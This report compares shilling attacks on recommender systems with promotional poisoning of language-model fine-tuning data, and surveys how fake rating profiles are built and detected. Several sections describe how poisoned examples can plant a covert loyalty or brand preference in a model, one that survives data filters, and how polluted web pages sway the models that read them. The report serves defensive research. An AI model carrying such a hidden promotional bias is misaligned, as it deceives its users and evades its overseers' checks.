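# Detecting promotional data poisoning: what defences against fake recommender profiles offer for screening fine-tuning data

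## What do fake recommender profiles and poisoned fine-tuning data have in common?

A shilling attack, also called profile injection, tries to manipulate a recommender system, the software that suggests films, books or products to its users, by adding fake accounts. The attacker gives each account a plausible set of ratings and has all of them rate one chosen product very high or very low. Researchers have studied these attacks since the early 2000s and have built detectors for the fake profiles, as well as recommendation algorithms that are less affected by them.

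Promotional data poisoning is a newer, related attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a language model's training data so that the model favours or disparages a brand, a person or a viewpoint. In both attacks, somebody with a stake in the outcome slips contributions into a pool of data that the operator cannot check line by line. How much the defences against fake profiles can help with poisoned training data depends on how similar the two attacks are.

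### Ratings, neighbours and fake users

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the ratings of users with similar tastes. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early automated version for Usenet, a network of discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and servers predicted how they would score articles they had not yet opened. The paper describes this task as filling in a mostly empty matrix of people and articles. The predictions are based on the assumption that people who agreed before will probably agree again.

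A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Mira has rated four books, and the system has to predict what she would give Book T.

| User | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Book T | Correlation with Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
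| Fake 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 |

The last column measures agreement on Books A to D, from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (tastes that rise and fall together). In the version that Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, used for his experiments, the system drops anyone below 0.1 and keeps the 20 closest of the rest. It then combines them:

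*predicted rating = Mira's average + Σ(correlation × deviation) ÷ Σ|correlation|*

A neighbour's deviation is how far their rating of Book T is from their own average, which is 3 for everyone in this table. Carla's high rating doesn't count because she disagrees with Mira about everything else. Ben and Dev rated Book T one and two points below their averages, so without the fake users the predicted rating is 1.5. The two fake users raise it to 3.3. This difference of 1.8 is the prediction shift, the change in an item's predicted rating that an attack causes. Researchers usually average it over many users.

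Book T is the target. The fakes' ratings of Books A to D are filler, meant to make each profile look like an ordinary reader's. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a third part to the fake profile, a few deliberately selected items such as popular titles, and notes that fake users may now write reviews as well as leave ratings. An attack that raises the target's standing is called a push, and one that lowers it is called a nuke.

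The most obvious attackers are sellers. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, pointed to abuse of Amazon's recommenders on at least two occasions and to eBay users who bought good feedback from one another. They also cited Sony Pictures' admission in 2001 that it had invented critics to praise its films, which shows the same motive although it didn't involve a recommender. Other attackers may want to wreck a system so that its users leave. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute such sabotage mostly to rival platforms, and the promotion or demotion of particular items to individual vendors. Both kinds of attacker have limited budgets, know little about how the system works and must avoid detection.

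*Shilling attacks against collaborative recommender systems*, a review of two decades of this work, attributes the systems' vulnerability to fake profiles to their openness. Williams held that no collaborative system could be wholly unaffected while it accepts new profiles and lets them influence its output. New attacks still challenge the defences. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report a coordinated attack that makes representative detectors less effective.

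### How a language model acquires a preference

A language model fresh from pretraining, the first long pass over a huge body of text, does little except continue the text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, funding for faith-based groups and the Gregorian calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

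Much of that further training is fine-tuning, which has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning uses instructions paired with good responses, and trains the model to predict each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference tuning uses comparisons. In the setting that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, an annotator picks the better of two answers to a query. Annotators are usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score *r* and the annotator prefers answer 1 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The odds are even when the scores are equal, and the annotator is nearly certain to pick the higher-scoring answer when the gap is wide.

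A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict the scores, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Lambert stresses that preference tuning works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. The instruction-and-response pairs and the comparisons together make up the fine-tuning corpus.

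Promotional poison in fine-tuning data can be a response that praises the target, or a comparison that marks the answer more favourable to it as the winner. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker also tampers with the training procedure. Only data poisoning resembles shilling with fake recommender profiles. The review also covers attacks with a trigger, a word or feature of the prompt that switches on the planted behaviour, and attacks that need no change to the prompt, where the behaviour appears whenever a certain topic comes up. A promoter might want either, but a brand gains little if the promotion appears only when customers type a secret phrase.

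Papers on poisoned training data make different assumptions about who would do it and why. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) assumes a third-party data provider who contributes a small part of the corpus and controls nothing else, on the grounds that organisations outsource data curation or use crowdsourced examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) consider "secret loyalties", where a model covertly advances some actor's interests. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers propaganda introduced earlier, during pretraining. These are assumptions made for experiments, whereas the Amazon and eBay episodes are recorded incidents. The motive is plausible, but that is weaker evidence than an identified attacker would be.

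### Promotion at the moment of answering

Commercial operators already promote brands through chatbots by publishing web pages for them to find, since many assistants search the web before they reply. This method is outside the subject of this report. In March 2026, China Central Television exposed operators who posted fake reviews online and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. To measure the effect, Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, replaced real brands with invented ones in saved search results and gave the results to 12 language models. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

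Screening a fine-tuning corpus would not stop this kind of promotion, because it reaches the model through search results when a user asks a question and does not change the model's weights. Its effect ends when the page is removed from the search results, whereas a preference learned in training persists whatever the model reads. The two can overlap, because a developer may later collect the same pages as training data. Luo and Chen also separate them by motive, listing sabotage for training-time poisoning and commercial promotion for web pages. That division looks too strict, since *Phantom Transfer* and the propaganda study both test whether training data can make a model favour one entity.

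### The correspondence

The parts of the two attacks correspond roughly as follows. This pairing is an inference from how the attacks work, and no experiment established it.

| Recommender system | Fine-tuning corpus | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | A contributor's batch of examples, or one example where nobody recorded the contributor | Loosely |
| Target item | Target brand, person or viewpoint | Well for a brand, less well for a viewpoint, which has no catalogue entry |
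| Filler ratings | Ordinary instructions and responses, and the innocuous text around a mention | In part: both disguise, but filler ratings also give a profile its influence |
| Push | Praise, or comparisons that favour the target | Well |
| Nuke | Disparagement, or comparisons that go against the target | Well |
| Share of profiles that are fake | Share of examples that are poisoned | Well; "poisoning rate" covers both |
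| Prediction shift | Change in the model's stated preferences | In purpose, though they share no unit |

The bottom row needs explaining because a language model does not predict ratings. Draganov and colleagues gave each model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ...", counted how often the answer was the target, and compared the count with that of a model trained on clean data. The propaganda study uses 20 pairs of completions that are identical except that the names of two competing entities are swapped, and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. A score of 0% means a bias against the attacker's choice, and 100% means a complete bias towards it. Both measures serve the same purpose as prediction shift and share its limitation. As Lam and Riedl remarked of recommenders, using such a measure requires knowing which item is under attack, and the operator does not know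 this.

### Where the likeness gives out

The first thing fine-tuning data lacks is a record of who contributed each example. GroupLens let readers use pseudonyms, but each reader's ratings stayed linked to one pseudonym, so the system could still group ratings from the same person. In the film ratings that Williams used, every user had rated at least 20 films, so a detector has at least 20 ratings by which to judge a suspicious user. Alpaca, the public dataset that Draganov and colleagues worked with, contains 52,000 instruction examples. A typical one asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit and answers with a single figure. It has no contributor or score attached, so a detector has no profile to examine.

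Ratings also share one scale. If a profile gives a film a 5 and everyone else gives it a 2, a program can compute the three-point difference without any information about the film. A paragraph about a phone has no ready equivalent of that difference. Somebody must first turn the text into numbers, and the choice of numbers largely determines what a detector can find. Comparisons are a partial exception, because each one records a choice between two answers. A team that kept its annotators' identifiers could assemble each person's choices into something like a rating profile. Recommender detectors could plausibly be adapted to such profiles, but this is an inference.

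The two attacks also differ in a way the filler row doesn't show. In the neighbour method, a fake profile has to resemble Mira's before it can influence what she sees, so filler ratings provide influence as well as disguise. Williams built a defence on this constraint. Profiles that depart from the known effective patterns should do less damage, so a detector for those patterns at least forces the attacker into weaker or larger attacks. In fine-tuning, every example in the corpus contributes to the training whether or not it resembles the others. An attacker there may not have to trade stealth for effect in the same way, though this too is inferred from the mechanics and has not been measured.

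The most serious difference is that a language model extends what it learns well beyond the examples it saw. In the formula above, a fake profile can raise Book T only by rating Book T, so the evidence is always somewhere in the data. Draganov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on strings of random numbers gave a model a preference for owls, although the effect nearly vanished when the model that wrote the numbers and the model trained on them came from different families. In their own study, they found that a planted preference can survive every data-level defence they tried, including filters built with full knowledge of the attack. Recommender detectors in effect look for suspicious statements about the target, and a detector that does the same for fine-tuning data can fail because the data may contain no such statements.

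### Scoring a detector

Work in both fields often evaluates detectors by recall, false positive rate and precision. Recall is the share of the poison that a detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of clean data that it flags by mistake, and precision is the share of flagged data that is poison. Williams reports recall under the name sensitivity, and replaces the false positive rate with specificity, which is one minus that rate. He had used precision in earlier work but moved away from it because it does not measure how many honest users a detector throws out. Honest users with unusual tastes are the persistent problem, because their profiles can look a lot like attacks, yet serving them is one of the main strengths of collaborative filtering. Fine-tuning data poses a similar problem, since a sincere answer may happen to recommend a product.

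Precision still matters to whoever has to read the flagged examples, and it falls sharply when poison is rare. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the rate at which Draganov and colleagues set one of their filters. In a corpus the size of Alpaca, with 52,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, it would flag 468 poisoned examples and 2,574 clean ones, a precision of about 15%. If only 0.1% were poisoned, it would flag 47 poisoned examples and nearly 2,600 clean ones, or about 55 clean examples for each poisoned one.

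## How do fake profiles push an item up the rankings?

Research on shilling attacks goes back to *Promoting Recommendations* by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002). *Collaborative recommendation* (2004), by O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, analysed mathematically how easily fake users can disturb the neighbour method and compared the theory with experiments. It assumed an extremely well-informed attacker who could copy whole profiles of genuine users and add a high rating for the target. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, took the terms "push" and "nuke" from this work but considered it unlikely that a real attacker could match the data so exactly.

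Lam and Riedl, also in 2004, gave their attacker much less information. Their fake users relied on summary statistics that many sites publish, such as average ratings, and still pushed the item up the rankings. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise found that attackers can succeed with little knowledge of the domain.

### The parts of a fake profile

Williams divides every fake profile into the target item, the selected items, the filler and the items left unrated. The selected items link the profile to the users the attacker wants to reach, though some attacks leave them out. The filler is a random sample of the rest of the catalogue. Every push attack gives the target the highest possible rating, so these attacks differ only in the selected items and the filler.

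| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Scattered around the average of all ratings in the system | The overall average |
| Average | None | Scattered around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, all with the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
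| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, all with the top rating | The lowest rating | What that group likes |

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, distinguishes the effort of gathering knowledge from the effort of entering ratings. The random attack requires little knowledge, but it usually needs a rating for almost every item before it has much effect. The average attack requires more knowledge but can work with a small amount of filler. That knowledge is often public. Lam and Riedl noted that MovieLens, the film recommendation site their group runs, shows average ratings to its users, as does the Internet Movie Database.

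The bandwagon attack does not need such figures. Its fake profiles include a few bestsellers, which anyone can identify without access to the system. Because bestsellers collect a large share of all ratings, these profiles overlap with nearly everybody's. Williams reports that, against the neighbour method, this attack is nearly as effective as the average attack.

An attacker can turn any of these into a nuke by giving the target the lowest rating, but Williams found that attacks that work well for pushing an item do not always work well for nuking one. One of the most effective nukes in his tests was also among the crudest, giving the target the lowest rating and all the filler the highest, and it required no knowledge of the system.

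### Alice and Item6

In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006), Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues illustrated a push with an invented reader, Alice. She has rated four books 5, 2, 3 and 3, and the system has to predict her rating of a fifth, Item6. Eve, who wants to sell Item6, has added three fake profiles that rate it 5.

| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 |
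|---|---|---|
| User6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| User2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 1 |
| User4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Attack3 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Attack2 | 0.89 | 5 |

Three other genuine users have correlations of −1.00 with Alice and do not affect the prediction. For simplicity, the example uses only the closest neighbour. Before the attack, this is User6, who gave Item6 a 2, so the system predicts that Alice would also give it a 2. After Eve adds her profiles to the database, the closest neighbour is Attack1 and the prediction becomes 5.

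A system that relies on only one neighbour is unusually easy to fool. Applied to the same ratings, the weighted formula from the Mira example predicts that Alice would rate Item6 about 2.5 before the attack and 3.7 after it. The genuine neighbours' ratings still lower the prediction, but the attack moves it from well below Alice's average rating of 3.25 to above it.

Attack1's perfect correlation with Alice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two have rated only two books in common. A correlation over two books is always 1 or −1 if each reader gave the two books different ratings. To discount correlations based on few shared items, Lam and Riedl's recommender multiplied the correlation by *n*/50 when two users had rated *n* items in common and *n* was below 50. With two shared books, a correlation of 1 would fall to 0.04.

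Lam and Riedl had their fake users rate every film in the catalogue to overcome this discount. This made the profiles influential but conspicuous, since hardly anyone has seen 3,404 films. They acknowledged that an operator could easily detect these attacks by looking for users with implausibly many ratings.

### What a small number of profiles can do

Lam and Riedl tested their attacks on nearly a million MovieLens ratings from 7,463 users. They pushed 22 films, from obscure titles to long-standing favourites, and measured the average prediction shift on the 1-to-5 rating scale. They ran each attack against a user-based algorithm, which is the neighbour method used for Mira and Alice, and an item-based algorithm, which compares films instead of people.

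| Fake users | Random attack, user-based | Average attack, user-based | Random attack, item-based | Average attack, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Increasing the number of fake profiles from 25 to 100 adds only about a quarter to the effect of the average attack on the user-based algorithm. Even 25 profiles, about 0.3% of the user base, raised predictions by a full point, so a low poisoning rate does not guarantee a small effect.

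Customers see a list of recommendations more often than a predicted rating, and half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. Lam and Riedl therefore counted how many of the 22 target films appeared in each user's top 40. With the user-based algorithm, a hundred average-attack profiles raised the average from 0.57 to between 11 and 12, an increase of 1,918%.

Operators usually measure quality by mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. It rose by only 0.019 in the same attack, because it covers the whole catalogue and 22 films are a tiny part of that. Lam and Riedl advised operators to watch for sudden changes in such measures but to "worry anyway".

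Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into users' lists, at least with the user-based algorithm. This helps attackers because new products have few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it and found none.

Williams and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They attacked 50 films one at a time and averaged the results over a sample of about 50 users. Their main comparison used a 1% attack, or about ten fake profiles. For each attack and algorithm, they chose the amount of filler that produced the largest shift.

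As in the earlier results, the average attack moved user-based predictions considerably more than the random attack did, and the item-based algorithm was more resistant to both. To show how much a shift matters, Williams and colleagues pointed out that the average rating in the data is 3.6. A shift of 1.4 would raise an average film to 5, the top of the scale. The largest shift in Lam and Riedl's table, 1.30, would raise it to 4.9.

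These figures are averages, and a film that already has a prediction of 4.5 can rise by only half a point. Mobasher and colleagues noted that a film may start so low that even a large rise leaves it off the recommendation list. A small shift can also make films appear on more lists. In Lam and Riedl's tests, the random attack moved item-based predictions by less than a tenth of a point. Yet with 100 fake users, the target films appeared in top-40 lists more than three times as often, though still less than once per list on average.

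### Why the segment attack is easy to miss

The item-based algorithm resists the first three attacks because of how it makes predictions. It finds films whose ratings follow a similar pattern to the target's, then averages the user's own ratings of those films, giving more weight to the most similar:

*predicted rating = Σ(similarity × user's own rating) ÷ Σ similarity*

An attacker can create whole user profiles but cannot delete genuine users' ratings of a film, so fake profiles supply only part of the evidence about which films resemble the target. Lam and Riedl recommended the item-based algorithm partly for this reason.

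Mobasher and colleagues showed in 2005 that this protection was limited. They first tailored an attack to one person, using fake profiles that gave top ratings to the target film and to that person's favourite films. It worked but was impractical, because the attacker would have to know each user's tastes. The segment attack instead targets a group whose tastes are easy to guess. A studio promoting a new horror film needs to know only that horror fans tend to like *Psycho* and *The Shining*, not who those fans are.

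In a segment profile, the target and the selected horror films have ratings of 5, and the remaining films, called filler, have ratings of 1. To measure how similar two films are, the algorithm takes each user who rated both, subtracts that user's average from each rating, and multiplies the two differences. Because most ratings in the profile are 1s, its average is low and its 5s are far above that average. Each fake user therefore adds a large positive amount to the similarity between the target and the horror films, and a negative amount to the similarity between the target and the filler.

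To test this, both DePaul University studies, from 2005 and 2006, defined horror fans as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Williams and colleagues found the effect of a 1% segment attack unremarkable when averaged over all users. But among horror fans, the attack raised the item-based algorithm's predictions by 0.6 and the user-based algorithm's by even more. The predictions of a third algorithm, which works from clusters of similar users, shifted less when the attack was small.

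The prediction formula explains the difference. The attack makes the target resemble horror films, so a fan's 4s and 5s for those films raise the target's predicted rating. The prediction is largely unaffected for users who have rated no horror films, and it should fall for users who gave them 1s. If one user in ten were a fan and nobody else's predictions moved, a rise of 0.6 among fans would raise the overall average by only 0.06.

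Mobasher and colleagues confirmed the result with a second group, built around Harrison Ford's films. They also varied how strictly they defined the horror group. The effect was strongest among users who liked three of the five films, but still strong among those who liked two. For these targeted users, the segment attack changed item-based predictions more than the average attack, which requires far more knowledge of the system.

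A seller loses little by reaching only this group, since its members are the most likely buyers. Williams adds that a narrow attack is safer. If a recommender suddenly suggests children's fantasy to readers of motorcycle manuals, some of them will complain, and the operator may investigate.

A promotional bias in a language model could go unnoticed in the same way. If the model favoured a brand of running shoe only when users asked about marathon training, a test that averaged over general questions would barely detect it. This is an inference from the recommender experiments, which used only film ratings.

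### Profiles optimised against a model

People designed all of the attacks above by reasoning about how recommenders work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead calculated which fake ratings to use. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker has a limited number of fake users, each allowed a limited number of ratings, and looks for the ratings that would help most.

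The systems studied use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. Training includes the fake ratings along with the genuine ones, so the fake ratings can change the numbers for items that genuine users see.

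The method of Li and colleagues estimates how a small change in each fake rating would alter the trained recommender, and adjusts the ratings step by step towards the attacker's goal. They expressed that goal as a formula, which in words is:

*attacker's gain = μ₁ × (disturbance to all predictions) + μ₂ × (predicted ratings of the target items)*

A saboteur would care about the first term, while a promoter would care about the second. Li and colleagues also considered a negative μ₁, which penalises disturbance. The attacker then wants to leave a "light trace", raising the target while everything else stays as it was. Lam and Riedl's attacks left overall accuracy almost unchanged as a side effect, but here the attacker can aim for that result. Another version of the method generates fake users who mimic normal ones.

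Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the recommender's algorithm, settings and data, which makes their attack a worst case. They justified this by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Real attackers seldom know this much, but Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) write in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that an attacker without access to the real recommender can optimise fake profiles against a substitute model.

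The main change for defenders was that they could no longer rely on knowing in advance what a fake profile looks like. A random or segment profile follows a fixed recipe, and Wang and colleagues observe that such recipes become detectable once someone works them out. An optimised profile has no standard form, because it depends on the recommender, the data and the attacker's goal.

Optimised attacks also weaken the case Williams made for detecting known patterns, which assumed that attackers who depart from those patterns will do less damage. Attackers can use optimisation to search for other profiles that work well and are also hard to detect, so they may lose little effectiveness by departing from the known patterns. This is an inference from the design of the attacks, and the actual loss depends on the recommender and the detector.

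Later attacks relied less on fixed rules. Wang and colleagues describe PoisonRec, which uses reinforcement learning to choose what fake users do, and other methods that promote an item by rewriting its text. CopyAttack selects real user profiles from one service and reproduces them in another, so it can use copied profiles, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, without access to the victim's own database. The filler in such a profile records a real person's tastes, so a detector that looks for artificial filler will find little. The profiles' shared support for the same target is more dependable evidence.

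## How do statistical detectors recognise fake profiles?

Some detectors for shilling attacks examine one profile at a time for unusual ratings, some look for profiles that resemble one another too closely, and others look for sudden changes in how people rate an item. The attacks each approach can find depend on its assumptions about the attacker.

### Unusual ratings in one profile

In 2005 Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA. The idea behind it is that an attacker seldom knows a system's ratings well enough to imitate real users, so a fake profile should disagree with the averages, above all about the target. For each item in the profile, the measure takes the gap between the user's rating and the item's average, then divides it by the number of ratings the item has. It averages the results over the profile:

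*RDMA = Σ (|user's rating − item's average| ÷ item's number of ratings) ÷ number of items in the profile*

Williams also used a version called weighted degree of agreement, which keeps the sum but leaves out the final division.

Suppose a fake profile gives the target a 5. If the target is an obscure film with 5 ratings and an average of 2, this rating adds 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 to the sum. If the target has 100 ratings and an average of 3.6, the same rating adds 1.4 ÷ 100 = 0.014, about a fortieth as much.

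If the profile also rates 50 filler films that have 100 ratings each, and every filler rating is one point away from the film's average, the fillers add 0.5 to the sum. The obscure target raises the total to 1.1, more than double that of an honest user with the same 50 ratings. The popular target raises it to 0.514, which no sensible threshold could separate from 0.5. Williams's preferred variant squares each film's number of ratings before dividing, so the obscure target adds more than 800 times as much as the popular one, up from about 40 times.

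This bias towards obscure items partly helps the defender, because films with few ratings are also the easiest to push. But the fake ratings change the average that the formula uses. If ten fake users all give the obscure film a 5, it has 15 ratings and an average of 4. Each fake rating is then one point from the average and adds 0.067 instead of 0.6. An honest viewer who gave the film a 2 is two points away and adds 0.133, so on this item the honest viewer looks more suspicious than the fakes.

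Two other features do not use the averages. The first, similarity to nearest neighbours, is the average correlation between a profile and the *k* profiles most like it. Profiles that software generates from one recipe tend to resemble one another more than real people's profiles do. Williams used two versions. One averaged over 450 neighbours, about half the database, but was uninformative for profiles of ordinary length. The other used only the two closest neighbours, gave less weight to similarities based on few shared films, and was informative for most of that range of lengths.

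The second is profile length. It compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average number, and divides the difference by a measure of how much lengths vary across all users:

*length variance = |user's number of ratings − average number| ÷ Σ (each user's number − average number)²*

The denominator is the same for every user, so the ranking depends only on how far a user's number of ratings is from the average. Few people would type in ratings for a thousand films, but a program can do so easily.

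### Features built for known attacks

Detectors using these general features could not distinguish some attackers from honest but eccentric users, especially when profiles were short. Williams, Burke and Mobasher therefore added features that test whether a profile fits a particular attack.

For the average attack, a program takes each item with the top rating in turn and treats it as the possible target. It then measures how closely the remaining ratings follow the items' averages:

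*filler variance = Σ (user's rating − item's average)² ÷ number of remaining items*

The program keeps whichever candidate gives the lowest value. A very low value is suspicious because real people disagree with the average about something. Under RDMA, by contrast, disagreement is the warning sign, so an attacker who copies the averages should look normal by RDMA but abnormal by this measure.

The feature for the segment attack is simpler: it is the user's highest rating minus the average of all their lower ratings. A segment profile gives 5s to the target and selected items and 1s to the filler, so the difference is 4, the largest possible on a five-point scale. For an honest user whose highest rating is 5 and whose other ratings average 3.2, the difference would be 1.8.

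Williams compared the features by information gain, which is how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. In a 5% attack on MovieLens 100K, about 47 of 990 profiles are fake. The initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.276 bits per profile, so a feature that separated fake from genuine profiles perfectly would score that much.

| Feature | Random attack | Average attack | Segment attack |
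|---|---|---|---|
| Profile length | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| Weighted deviation, rating count squared | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.229 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Weighted degree of agreement | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Similarity to 450 nearest neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Filler variance | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.222 |
| Gap between top-rated items and the rest | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.276 |

The gap feature perfectly separates segment attack profiles from genuine ones. Filler variance performs poorly against the average attack, even though Williams designed it for that attack, but performs much better against the segment attack.

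Profile length scored highly partly because of how the features were tested. Williams averaged the results over eight filler sizes, from 3% to 100% of the catalogue, and half of those sizes were 40% or more. A profile with 40% filler rates more than 670 films, while the average user in this MovieLens dataset rated 106. Any detector can find such profiles. With 3% filler, a fake profile has about 50 ratings, which is not unusual. Almost all the features became less informative as profiles got shorter, and those built for particular attacks lost the most.

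### Training a classifier on the features

No single feature is reliable enough, so the DePaul researchers trained classifiers to combine the features. A classifier learns from labelled examples of fake and genuine profiles, then labels new ones. Training directly on the ratings would have been impractical, because most users rate few films and an attacker could choose any film as the target. The features reduce each profile to a short list of numbers that does not depend on which film is the target.

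Williams and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on just two features, the weighted degree of agreement and the gap feature. The training data contained segment attacks aimed at one group of users, and the test was a 1% attack aimed at horror fans. Averaged over eight filler sizes, the tree detected all 9 fake profiles and wrongly flagged 0.7 of the 943 genuine users, a precision of about 93%. However, this result covers only the type of attack on which the tree was trained.

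Williams set a harder task, in which a classifier had to recognise several kinds of push and nuke attacks using 15 features. He split the MovieLens users' ratings in half for training and testing, and built a training set with 19 attacks of different types and sizes. Fake profiles made up 10.5% of the training set.

With a 1% attack, the detector easily found random and bandwagon profiles, even those with little filler. Average and segment profiles were harder to find when they had little filler. The false positive rate stayed between about 0.5% and 3%.

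Larger attacks were sometimes harder to detect. With 3% filler, recall for random, average and bandwagon attacks fell as the number of fake profiles grew. Williams suggested that the fakes were making their own patterns look normal. The obscure film with ten fake ratings shows how this can happen. Segment attacks, by contrast, became easier to detect as they grew, because their profiles are so alike that they stood out in larger numbers. The classifier missed most segment attacks when they were very small.

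Williams also measured how much damage remained after detection. The earlier algorithm by Chirita and colleagues gives each profile a probability of being fake and reduces its influence accordingly:

*adjusted similarity = similarity × (1 − probability that the profile is fake)*

This cut the prediction shift from small average attacks by half or more. Williams got better results by removing suspected profiles altogether, except against the largest attacks. But his classifier did worse than the older algorithm against the smallest segment attacks.

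Excluding genuine users by mistake had little effect on prediction accuracy. When there was no attack, the classifier excluded about 3% of genuine profiles from the calculations, and the average prediction error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not a statistically significant difference. At that rate, a database of 943 genuine users and 9 fakes would have about 28 false alarms, so at most a quarter of the flagged profiles would be fake. An operator can accept this if it only ignores flagged profiles when making predictions, but closing those accounts would be much harder to justify.

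In a further experiment, a decision tree correctly identified the type of attack for 97.38% of profiles. Most of its mistakes confused bandwagon with random attacks, which have the same kind of filler. This accuracy figure is probably too high, since it comes from cross-validation within the training data. Williams had avoided cross-validation in the main experiment because the same film would be the target in both training and testing.

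All these classifiers assume that the attacker uses a method the defender already knows, and small changes to that method can make them less effective. They also need labelled examples. Williams made his by adding fake profiles to MovieLens and assuming that everyone already in it was honest. In *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (2020), Sundar, Li and colleagues describe later classifiers that cope with having far more genuine profiles than fake ones by using techniques such as boosting, which gives more weight to examples the classifier got wrong. They attribute the growing preference for methods that don't need labels to the lack of recommender data that identifies real attackers.

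### Profiles that do not vary like real ones

In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007), Mehta objected that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. He proposed methods that use the structure of the ratings and need no labelled attacks. He had worked on the problem with Hofmann and Fankhauser in *Lies and propaganda* earlier that year, and he returned to it with Nejdl in a longer study in 2009.

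The best known of these methods, Mehta's, uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. It treats each user as a variable and each film as an observation of how the users respond, which reverses the usual arrangement.

The first step is to calculate a covariance for every pair of users. In a simple version, *x* is a user's rating of a film minus that user's average, or zero if the user has not rated the film. With *m* films in the catalogue, the covariance of users *u* and *v* is:

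*C(u, v) = (1/m) × Σ x(u, film) × x(v, film)*

A film adds to the sum only if both users rated it. It adds a positive amount if both rated it above their own averages or both rated it below. The covariance is therefore large when two users have rated many of the same films and reacted to them in the same way. The user covariance matrix is a table of these values, with one row and one column for each user.

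The second step finds the leading principal component of this matrix. This is a set of weights, one for each user, that captures as much of the shared variation as possible. A user's weight is called a loading, and the loadings satisfy:

*λ × loading(u) = Σ C(u, v) × loading(v)*

Here the number λ measures how much variation the component explains. The equation means that users have large loadings if they vary together with many others who also have large loadings. The next components do the same for the variation that the first leaves unexplained.

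Fake profiles tend to have small loadings because of how attackers choose filler. Suppose that every profile in MovieLens 100K contained 168 films, or 10% of the catalogue. If genuine users all chose from the 400 best-known films, any two would share about 71. A fake user who chose at random from all 1,682 films would share only about 17 with any other user, genuine or fake. Two fakes might agree closely about those 17 films, and so have a high correlation, but still have a low covariance across the whole catalogue.

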